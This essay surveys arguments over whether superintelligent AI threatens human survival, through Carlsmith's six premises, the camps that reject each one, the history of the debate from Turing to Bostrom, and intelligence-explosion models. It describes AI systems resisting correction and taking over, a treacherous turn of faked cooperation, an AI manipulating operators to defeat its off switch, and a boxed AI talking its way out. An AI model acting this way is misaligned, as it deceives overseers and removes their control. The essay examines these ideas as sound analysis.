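# Does superintelligent AI threaten human survival? The optimistic and the cautious arguments

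## The argument in six premises and who rejects which

Superintelligence usually means an AI that would far exceed the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, but several companies are trying, and experts disagree sharply about what would follow. Some think the chance that it would end human life, or human control of the future, is close to zero. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies at about one half.

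The worry is decades old, and by 2015 public figures such as the physicist Stephen Hawking were voicing it. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, signed by hundreds of AI experts and other notable people. The signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Meta's leaders did not sign.

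The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. In their preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. Because the statement gave no probability, mechanism or remedy, people with very different views could sign it. The signatories include the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects humans to merge with their machines. Critics suspected the company leaders of seeking publicity, or rules that would shut out rivals. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answers that the same leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. That is a fair point about their sincerity, but it does not show that the warnings are correct.

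### Extinction, loss of control and alignment

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defined superintelligence in a way that excludes Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it was good at only one narrow task. His definition also excludes large corporations and the scientific community. They can do things no single person can, but their parts are too loosely connected to form one intellect.

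An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The term therefore includes a loss of control in which humans survive but can never again decide their own future.

A story from *AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, shows how extinction differs from permanent loss of control. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes the grimmer of its endings as an example of the forecasts he distrusts. For about three months, an AI called Consensus-1 covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels while people go on living in between, no longer in control of the planet. In mid-2030 the AI finds them too much of an impediment and drives humanity extinct, killing almost everyone with biological weapons and sending drones after the survivors. If Consensus-1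 had instead kept people in a reserve forever, the catastrophe would have been permanent loss of control without extinction.

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), counts three outcomes as failures to survive: extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It leaves out the case where AI systems hold political power but let people live their private lives much as they like. On the wider definition above, that case is an existential catastrophe if the arrangement can never end. Because definitions differ, two people who expect the same future may give very different probabilities of "doom". One survey of 1,580 AI researchers, which Alexander cites, asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so we can't tell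 from an answer which of the two the respondent feared.

Alignment means making an AI's goals and conduct match what its makers or humanity want. The two may want different things. Cappelen and colleagues observe that a company will want AI workers that promote its own success, often at the expense of other companies and the people in them. They also note that human survival requires much less than full alignment, since an AI that cared only about obscure mathematics and had no reason to get rid of anyone would not threaten humanity.

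### The six premises

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, broke the case for danger into six premises and gave each a rough probability. His list runs from the feasibility of capable, planning AI systems to the claim that losing power to them would be a catastrophe. A version that also takes in the speed of progress and the proposed ways out goes like this:

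1. People will build superintelligence. The brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, where a computer chip can tick two billion times. Whoever gets there first also stands to gain a great deal.
2. It may arrive too fast for people to test it and correct its faults. The usual reason is an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in ability that occurs when AI systems improve AI systems.
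3. Its goals may differ from those of humanity. Behind this stands the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Carlsmith's illustration is a program whose goal is to lose at chess: more intelligence makes it better at losing and does not make it want to win.
4. Almost any goal gives it reason to gain power and resist correction. Bostrom's term for this is instrumental convergence. Very different goals all give an agent the same reasons to survive, to gather resources and to stop others from changing it.
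5. It could defeat humanity, and people would then die or lose control for good. Takeover is the word for AI systems gaining decisive power over humanity against its will, whether one system does it or many.
6. Neither joining with AI nor human institutions would prevent this in time. Joining here includes merging, in which a human mind connects to AI so closely that the person becomes part of the more capable system. Institutions means laws, regulators, treaties and the companies' own controls.

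Premises 2 and 3 contain the word "may" because the argument is meant to show a serious danger, not a certain one. People who expect extinction by default hold stronger versions of both premises, without the "may".

### What happens when one premise fails

Each premise assumes the earlier ones are true, so the probability that all six hold is the chance of premise 1, times the chance of premise 2 if premise 1 is true, and so on. A critic therefore needs to refute only one premise. If someone gives each premise an 80 percent chance, the product is about 26 percent. Lowering any one premise to 20 percent brings the product below 7 percent.

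But that number is the probability of only one route to disaster. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* contains eleven separate arguments, many of which don't depend on all six premises.

The assumption of a sudden take-off is the easiest to drop. Carlsmith separates five things that people mean by the term: very fast progress, progress that breaks with past trends, progress that leaves one actor far ahead, an intelligence explosion, and a single system that keeps improving itself. His argument assumes none of them. If the most capable systems all seek power in ways nobody intended, and also drive most of the world's science and economic growth, humans are in a weak position however long it took to get there. He points out that no single human rules the world, yet chimpanzees still have no say in it. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*,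 describes an even slower path. In her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller AI-driven harms weaken economic and political structures until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Premise 1 matters less than it seems, because the danger may not require superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues ask readers to imagine millions of AI systems of roughly human ability in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy. Their numbers might make them dangerous in the way that superior intelligence does in the standard argument.

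Some of the danger remains even without premise 4. AI Impacts describes people handing over one decision after another because the AI decides better, until humans no longer control anything. This could happen without any AI wanting power. AI Impacts also raises the objection that people already own plenty of software that is far better than they are at its job, and they do not seem to lose power to it. That objection is more persuasive for a route planner than for a system that also chooses the destination. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios in which AI kills nearly everyone by who, if anyone, meant to kill: states, other institutions, individuals, the AI itself, or no one. Only one of these five categories requires an AI that intends to kill.

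A critic can also reject one version of a premise without rejecting the premise itself. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls most doom scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that uses human bodies as raw material. Premise 5 does not depend on that scenario. In Carlsmith's version, it is enough that people compete with the AI for resources or threaten its plans, even if it does not hate them or want their atoms.

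Cappelen and colleagues ask instead how humanity might survive, and find four main ways. Powerful AI may prove too hard to build, humanity may ban the research, powerful AI may have no goal that requires destroying people, or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that do. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Someone who gives each an even chance of working if the earlier ones fail is left with a one-in-sixteen chance of destruction, which is very high for an outcome this bad. The logic is the same as in the six premises, but the optimist now has to say which of the four will work and why.

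### Who rejects which premise

The cautious position is that the danger is large enough to decide whether and how anyone builds superintelligence. The optimistic position is that catastrophe is very unlikely, or that people can handle it as it comes, or that the risk is worth taking. The main camps on both sides, and who holds each view:

- Superintelligence is not near (against premise 1). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus holds that larger language models will not add up to general intelligence, because the ability to plan does not come from scale.
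- It will be easy to steer (against premises 3 and 4). Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, puts the will to dominate down to natural selection in one species of primate and denies that intelligence brings it along.
- Humans will merge with it (against premise 6). Kurzweil expects people to join their minds to AI and share in its abilities, which would leave no separate and superior party to fear.
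- Institutions will cope (against premises 2 and 6). The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology that will spread over decades, slowly enough for laws and organisations to adapt.
- The benefits justify the risk (against none of the six). A pseudonymous forum writer, wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than "even a moderate existential risk".
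- Extinction is the default (accepts all six). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the danger since the early 2000s, holds that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

Marcus's doubt is a reason to expect the danger later more than a reason to rule it out. Cappelen and colleagues note that objections like his, about architecture or a shortage of training data, apply to the next few decades but hardly at all to the next few thousand years. The record counts against his doubt even in the near term. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, describes the limits that sceptics saw in successive versions of GPT, OpenAI's series of models, and the later versions that passed them.

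*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out a formal version of the argument for trusting institutions, as a series of checkpoints. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it gain access to weapons of mass destruction and lose the ability to switch it off. They could step in at each point. If the argument is right, humans can prevent the catastrophe, but they may not do so. Carlsmith gives examples for both sides. Countries have held back from human cloning, but warming continues even though the greenhouse effect was first calculated in 1896.

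*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues briefly for the default view. It says that humans can survive in only a few of the states the Earth might be in, so an AI able to transform the planet, and too powerful for anyone to stop, would probably produce a state in which they can't. This argument covers only an AI that goes into use "absent any effort to render it safe", so a person can accept it and still expect such an effort to succeed.

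The optimists do not share a theory. The future Kurzweil expects depends on machines that Marcus thinks are a long way off. Narayanan and Kapoor count on decades of gradual adjustment, whereas wolajacy fears that a pause would drive away the investment behind present progress and that restarting would be hard. Pinker finds most of the doom scenarios absurd, while wolajacy takes the risk seriously but would accept it. Someone unsure which of them is right may reasonably give several of them some weight, since one way of avoiding disaster is enough. But nobody can add up their confidence as if each had supplied another reason to expect a good outcome, because the others reject that reason.

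The six premises assume that losing the future to machines would be bad, and a few people dispute this. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one). Émile Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took this to mean that AI should replace humanity, and that Marcus, despite his doubts about present AI, found it terrifying. Carlsmith writes, more mildly, that sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be the right path, provided that people choose it knowingly and the machines do not force it on them.

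## How the two sides formed, from the 1950s to 2014

In the 1950s most people assumed that a machine could only do what its makers had put into it, so anyone warning about superintelligence first had to argue that thinking machines were possible. These early warnings were not replies to optimists, and the same person often expressed both hope and alarm, sometimes in the same paper.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

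In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester, Alan Turing disputed the claim that no machine could think for its owner. Turing, a mathematician who had worked out the basic principles of computation before the war, expected machines to learn, and thought that once they began to think they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Because they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another, he believed people would at some stage have to expect them to take control.

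Turing took this last idea from the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world and that people should destroy every one of them. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) begins its timeline of early arguments with Butler's essay. Turing did not recommend destroying machines, and he offered no plan for keeping control of them. He expected opposition from intellectuals who feared for their jobs.

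In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in much more detail that building a machine does not guarantee that people can always step in and change what it is doing. His evidence was a checkers program that learned from the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer with tactics the programmer had not foreseen.

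Wiener worried partly about speed. A machine may act so fast that people understand what it did only when it is too late to object, even if the machine is no cleverer than they are. He also worried about purpose, which he illustrated with old stories. The sorcerer's apprentice sets a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he doesn't know the spell that stops it. In W. W. Jacobs's tale of the monkey's paw, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in factory machinery. Wiener's modern examples were a bottle factory set to maximum output, which ruins its owner by making bottles nobody will buy, and a military machine trained on war games, which might win on points while sacrificing national survival. He wrote that if people can't interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better make certain beforehand that its goal is "the purpose which we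 really desire" and not an imitation of it.

This could happen without malice or superhuman intelligence, but only if people gave a machine control of something important and then failed to stop it in time. Wiener did not estimate how likely that was. He thought the brain would stay ahead of machines at some level of reasoning for a long while. By 1964 the subject had reached the business press. In *Fortune*, Gilbert Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) described a fear that computers would push most people into a humiliating and inferior role, and another that people would let computers make their moral and social decisions for them.

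I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing at Bletchley Park, was at first hopeful about machines smarter than people. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He meant roughly what people now call superintelligence, and he expected it to design still better machines. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat connects this hope with the Second World War and the Cold War in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book on AI. Early computers had helped to defeat Germany, and by the 1960s Good saw a nuclear arms race and other problems that only better thinking seemed likely to solve.

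Good's optimism always came with warnings. People often quote his line that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humanity need ever make, but leave out his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. In 1959, in a passage that lukeprog quotes, he had already written that the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race. In 1970 he explained why an off switch would not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots.

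In 1998 the computer society of the IEEE, an engineers' professional body, gave Good an award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. Barrat got a copy years later from Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton. In it Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He called people "lemmings" and thought that, because of international competition, they could not prevent the machines from taking over.

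The evidence for this reversal is one private note, and its wording, "suspects", is mild. The reason he gave was that, at 82, he no longer believed rival countries could hold back. It did not involve any discovery about machines, which he had known for almost forty years might exterminate people.

### Vinge's forecast and Moravec's welcome

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) added a timeline to Good's idea. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, presented the paper at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He argued that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making similar promises for thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if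 the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He called it the Singularity, a point beyond which existing ways of understanding the world no longer work.

He also described what would happen if he was wrong. Single neurons might do far more computing than most researchers assumed, so the hardware of 1992 could be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, leaving powerful machines that never "wake up". Computing power kept growing instead, and the window he predicted has four years left.

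Vinge thought no one could prevent superintelligent AI, even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. This explains well why a ban would be hard, but it doesn't show that a ban is impossible. Governments that were all equally afraid would have a reason to hold one another to a ban, and Vinge hardly considers that case.

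Vinge was just as doubtful about the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler's proposal to lock a superhuman machine away and examine its results in safety. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of the captive's own time, he argued, the captive could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He thought building rules into the machine's mind would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than a machine without them, and competition would favour the dangerous version. The house example assumes that the captive wants to get out. Whether a machine would want to depends on its goals, which Vinge says little about.

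Vinge expected that if the Singularity could be neither prevented nor confined, the time after it would be "pretty bad", and physical extinction was possible. He wrote that people could still choose the starting conditions, although nobody could be sure which choices were right. He hoped that raising human intelligence might open a better path. In a second version of the paper, *Technological Singularity* (1993), the most he could ask for was that humans would become their own successors.

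In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea, and several of them were critical:

- The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford replied that nothing works perfectly. Glitches and power failures would interrupt any runaway, most of humanity would take no part in it, and those who did would still depend on the physical world and the people in it.
- David Brin, another novelist with a training in science, placed the Singularity in a long line of hopes for transcendence through knowledge, from Marxism to cheap nuclear power. He believed in it all the same, because weapons of mass destruction were spreading and he thought the alternative too awful.
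- The writer Damien Broderick admitted that it sounded like religious prophecy. He passed on a warning from Anders Sandberg, a researcher on such futures, that "we can't predict anything after it" can end a discussion just as an appeal to God's will does, and leave people feeling helpless.
- Nick Bostrom objected to the same claim of unpredictability. If nothing about the later world were knowable, nobody would have any reason to try to make it go well.

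When he made this comment, Bostrom already thought that a superintelligence could have any goal, such as filling the universe with park benches. But he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one like that, and he expected the machine to have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. Over the next sixteen years, he came to think that mistake was much easier to make.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected much of what Vinge feared and looked forward to it. In 1995 he described his forecast to Charles Platt, who reported it in *Superhumanism*, an article for *Wired* magazine. By about 2040, robots would do every job better than people, and taxes on automated companies would support everyone from birth. Some companies would move research into space. One of them would go bankrupt and leave its machines unsupervised, and these would multiply,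 compete and evolve until they wanted the Earth as well. Moravec did not think humanity would last long after that, but he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

Moravec rejected Platt's description of this as a demise. He said the robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean extinction than a new generation of children does. He expected them to be curious about their origins and to re-create human civilisation in simulation. In a passage lukeprog quotes from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he had given a more practical reason for hurry. He argued that a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun would eventually threaten us, and that only a culture that grew fast enough would have a chance of surviving whatever happened.

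This argument depends heavily on the comparison with children, but children don't usually displace parents who are still alive. Robots would continue humanity only if they kept some of what humans care about. Moravec expected them to, because they would start from human programming, but in his own story they then evolve through unsupervised competition. His critics were more offended than analytical. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and the mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific". When Platt asked about people who wanted no part of this future, Moravec said they would get used to it.

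### Joy's proposal to give up research

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was alarmed by the optimists' own ideas. In 1998 he talked with Ray Kurzweil at a conference, and then read an early copy of Kurzweil's book on intelligent machines, along with Moravec's work. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" appeared in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because their products might copy themselves. These technologies would also require mostly knowledge, rather than the rare materials and large state programme needed for a nuclear weapon, so a small group or a single person could use them to do enormous damage. He proposed relinquishment, an agreement not to pursue certain kinds of research at all. He cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as evidence that this could work.

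Kurzweil replied in articles over the following year. He agreed that the dangers were real but argued that giving up whole fields would throw away their medical and economic benefits, and that only a totalitarian government could enforce it. Even then, he argued, the least responsible people would continue the work underground, without the open science needed to develop defences. He accepted narrower limits, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the wild, and pointed to the defences that had so far kept computer viruses in check.

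In *Can humanity stay on top?*, published in the *New Statesman* that spring, Colin Tudge (2000) expected computers to become cleverer than people within a few decades but saw no way to give up science. He argued that most of the world's six billion people needed high technology to stay alive, and that anyone who ignored a United Nations ban would soon rule the rest.

Joy wanted the research stopped because a few people with ordinary equipment could build something terrible, but that would also make a ban hard to enforce. A ban would be easier to enforce on a technology that needs enormous data centres, because inspectors can find them. Kurzweil's reply is therefore stronger for the future he and Joy were arguing about in 2000 than for one in which building superintelligence requires such data centres.

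### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who began as an enthusiast, is the best-known example of someone who changed his mind before 2014. In *Superintelligence*, a long review article, Ben Goertzel (2015) quotes the opening of an essay Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, while still a teenager. Yudkowsky reasoned that computing speed doubles every two years, but that once computers do the research, the next doubling will take one year, the one after that six months, and the one after that three. His numbers pointed to 2021, and he added, "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner."

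His reason was partly a moral argument, which he explained and argued against in a series of blog posts in 2008. If some things really are right, independently of what anyone thinks, the argument went, then a mind far more intelligent than any human would work out what they are and do them. If nothing is really right, then nothing of value is at stake, whatever the machine does. Neither case gave him a reason to wait or to spend time on the machine's goals.

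He helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build such a machine. Around the same time, he began to consider what should happen if his argument was wrong. If there was no moral truth for the machine to find, its makers would have to give it goals, and somebody would have to work out how. He treated this at first as a fallback, and the work led to a long document on "Friendly AI" in 2001.

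The fallback turned out to be very hard. Goertzel, who knew Yudkowsky in those years, says Yudkowsky was more and more struck by how hard it was to define "friendly to humans" clearly, and to make the machine keep its friendly goals while it rewrote itself into something nobody could understand.

While working on them, he came to think of intelligence as a process that searches for actions leading to some outcome. Nothing in such a search makes it replace that outcome with a better one. A superintelligence built to make paperclips could understand human morality and still have no reason to act on it. His first argument therefore failed at the step from knowing what is right to doing it, and the fallback was now the whole problem. By his own account, he realized that the machine he had wanted to build in his teens could have destroyed the world.

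This makes superintelligence unreliable. To call it deadly by default, he also had to claim that nearly all the goals a machine might end up with leave no room for people. Goertzel compares the result to what happens to ants under a construction site when the builders have nothing against them but put up the building anyway.

So Yudkowsky dropped the belief that intelligence brings morality. He still believed that superintelligence was possible, would probably come soon and would be overwhelmingly powerful, but this prospect, which had once excited him, now frightened him. His error also made him interested in how intelligent people fool themselves, and he wrote about rationality for much of the next decade. The institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hired mathematicians to work on the theory of safe goals.

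### Bostrom's book and Goertzel's reply

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* brought this argument out of mailing lists and blogs. Goertzel thinks Yudkowsky had already put forward nearly every big idea in it. Bostrom added order, detail and the manner of an Oxford philosopher, which made the subject respectable. Some of the ideas are older than either of them. A chapter on the danger imagines a machine with the goal "make us smile", which it meets by paralysing people's faces into constant grins. If told to make people happy, it puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. Wiener had used the story of the monkey's paw to warn about machines that carry out wishes literally.

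Other parts of Bostrom's book go well beyond Wiener. In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak, increasingly so as it gets smarter, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough to win. If that can happen, good behaviour during testing is poor evidence of good behaviour later, so he wanted most of the preparation done in advance. One option in the book is a tightly controlled international project whose scientists might have to live in isolation.

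The book reached people the mailing lists never had. Goertzel suspects it helped prompt the public warnings of Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking, and says it helped persuade Musk to give $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on making AI beneficial. The two largest shares of the money went to Yudkowsky's institute and Bostrom's institute at Oxford. In November 2015 *The New Yorker* published a long article on the subject, Raffi Khatchadourian's *The Doomsday Invention*. Peter Norvig of Google told Goertzel that the public had gone quite suddenly from being outraged that AI research was failing to being outraged that it might succeed.

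Goertzel was building an open-source system, OpenCog, that he hoped would lead to human-level AI, which he expected within one or two decades. He reduces the Bostrom and Yudkowsky position to six claims and accepts the first four: superintelligence is possible, it will probably come through machines that improve themselves, its path will be hard to predict, and its goals are likely to drift from the ones it started with. He partly accepts the fifth, that its goals will end up having little in common with human values, and mostly rejects the sixth, that this would quite likely end the human race.

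Goertzel's main complaint is that Bostrom shows terrible outcomes to be possible and then writes as though they were likely. The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what could exist in principle. Goertzel says the laws of thermodynamics also allow a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, and nobody plans for that. He argues that a mind picked at random from all possible minds might care nothing for people, but engineers will build particular systems, teach them and live alongside them, and those systems will grow from that start. He notes that the book has a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?" but no chapter on whether the default outcome is utopia.

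Goertzel is right on the logic, and anyone who puts a high probability on disaster needs a further argument for it. But his reply does not establish a low probability either. The fact that people will shape the machine is a reason to expect some connection with human values. How close a connection depends on how well the shaping works, and he had agreed that the goals would probably drift. He also argues that the winners of a contest among AI systems would be those that give little priority to preserving themselves or their goals and build the most powerful successors they can. That may be a fair point against assuming that every AI will try to survive, but it offers little reassurance to the people who would have to live alongside the winners.

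He made a more useful suggestion about the treacherous turn. Researchers, he said, could run experiments on AI systems well below human level to find out under what conditions they turn on their makers, and whether the way people treat them makes a difference.

Goertzel also objected on political grounds, because a small, secretive group with a monopoly on the technology alarmed him more than open development did. The Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, whom Goertzel quotes, called the plan "the highway to tyranny" and asked who would control the few. Goertzel repeated that only a global police state could enforce Joy's proposal to stop everything, and that it probably wouldn't work even then. He preferred an "AGI Nanny", a moderately superhuman system that would watch over dangerous technologies while people took the later steps slowly. He conceded that this would also be a kind of police state,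 but hoped that compassion and material plenty would make it unlike earlier ones. That outcome is possible, but he gives little reason to think it likely, and he had criticized Bostrom for the same fault.

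## Will superintelligence come, and how fast?

I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to set off an intelligence explosion because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so the machine would be better at that too. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke this into three steps, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which of them fails:

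1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human, within centuries.
2. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Within further decades, there will be AI as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers supports the first step with two arguments. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, made of parts that obey physical laws, and engineers should in time be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to produce intelligence faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom weakened the second argument by pointing out that intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, however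 rarely it does so elsewhere. In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on brain simulation.

Some philosophers object that a simulated brain might act intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers avoids the dispute by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone. This measure is enough for assessing the danger, since a machine that acts superintelligently will change the world whether or not it understands anything.

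The second step depends on how people reach human-level AI. Chalmers asks whether the method is extendible, meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at conceiving children doesn't make them more intelligent. Copying a brain more exactly wouldn't produce a genius either. Programs and learning algorithms, however, nearly always leave room for improvement. Today's AI comes from machine learning, so the second step now looks like the least doubtful of the three.

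Chalmers's third step assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. If a 10 percent gain instead led to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, intelligence would level off only about 21 percent above where it began. Chalmers finds the thesis plausible because the difference in ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet it enabled Turing to design a computer when the average person could design nothing of importance. This comparison is weak evidence for a law about machines, and most of the later debate is about this step.

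The argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It works with any skill if having more of it makes a system better at building systems with that skill, and if other important skills improve along with it. One of Chalmers's examples was programming, which AI companies now largely leave to AI.

All three steps of Chalmers's argument assume that there are no defeaters, his word for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others. A nuclear war or an energy shortage could be a defeater. So could a lack of will, if people don't want such machines, governments forbid them, or the machines choose not to build successors. Chalmers thought a lack of will or active prevention was the most likely obstacle. But when he discussed this at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not block the research,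 because a foreign power might then get there first. He concludes that superintelligence will come unless something, such as a ban, prevents it.

### The arithmetic of a runaway

Chalmers also gives an example about speed that builds on Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation. If each doubling of computer speed takes two years of design work, and the designers are AI systems running on the faster computers, successive doublings take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 calendar years, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit into four years. Chalmers acknowledges that physics rules out infinite speed, but he sees little reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the limit.

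The example assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Usually it takes more each time, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Economists measure this with a number, r, which is how many times AI ability doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles once. A return of r means that each doubling of ability needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before it. If AI does the research, the researchers are also twice as productive by then. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the one before. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months:

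| r | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12, 16, 22, 29 | Progress slows, no runaway |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.07 | 12, 11.5, 11, 10.5 | Runaway after about 271 months |
| 1.5 | 12, 9.5, 7.6, 6 | Runaway after about 58 months |

If r is above 1, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last, and the total time for all the doublings is finite. Chalmers's example is the extreme case, in which r is infinitely large. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, but even at 0.7, ability is sixteen times greater after about six and a half years. An r below 1 rules out a runaway, but superintelligence could still arrive.

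Current estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that AI has recently become about 2.5 times more efficient each year, meaning it does the same work with that much less computing. Research staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives an r of 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. In the formula above, an r of 0.45 makes the second doubling take 28 months, and an r of 2.52 gives a runaway in less than three years. The other published estimates he lists run from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models, except for one given only as a range from 1 to 4.

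Tadepalli argues that this r is only half of what an explosion needs. In the usual model, enough weak researchers equal one strong one, so some number of first-year students would do better AI research than the person who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds that implausible. In his own model, AI must both become cheaper to run and take over a growing share of the research tasks. If it only gets cheaper, people become the bottleneck on the tasks it still can't do. If it only takes over more tasks, a fixed stock of chips has to cover them all.

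Efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Since 2023, the length of software tasks that leading models can complete has doubled every 131 days, and on Tadepalli's assumptions, AI takes over about 60 percent of the remaining human research work with each doubling. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of his 200,000 simulations. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for uncertain data. When he sorts the simulations by how fast AI is getting cheaper, an explosion occurs in none of the slowest fifth and in 85 percent of the fastest fifth. The current rate is not well known.

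The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that enthusiasts' claim of extraordinary growth needs much better evidence than anyone has offered. One reason is that good ideas get harder to find in nearly every field. One of his examples is the computer chip. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom found that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

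The best reply uses the same example. Research effort rose 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times, so r was close to 5. It was well above 1 even though ideas became much harder to find, so Thorstad's observation does not settle whether r is above or below 1. His case is stronger on how long r can stay high. AI researchers have already used up some easy gains, such as deleting duplicate text from the training data, and a runaway requires r to stay above 1 through many further doublings.

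### Computing power and rival firms

Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips that AI research needs for experiments, and a shortage of them could slow progress. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

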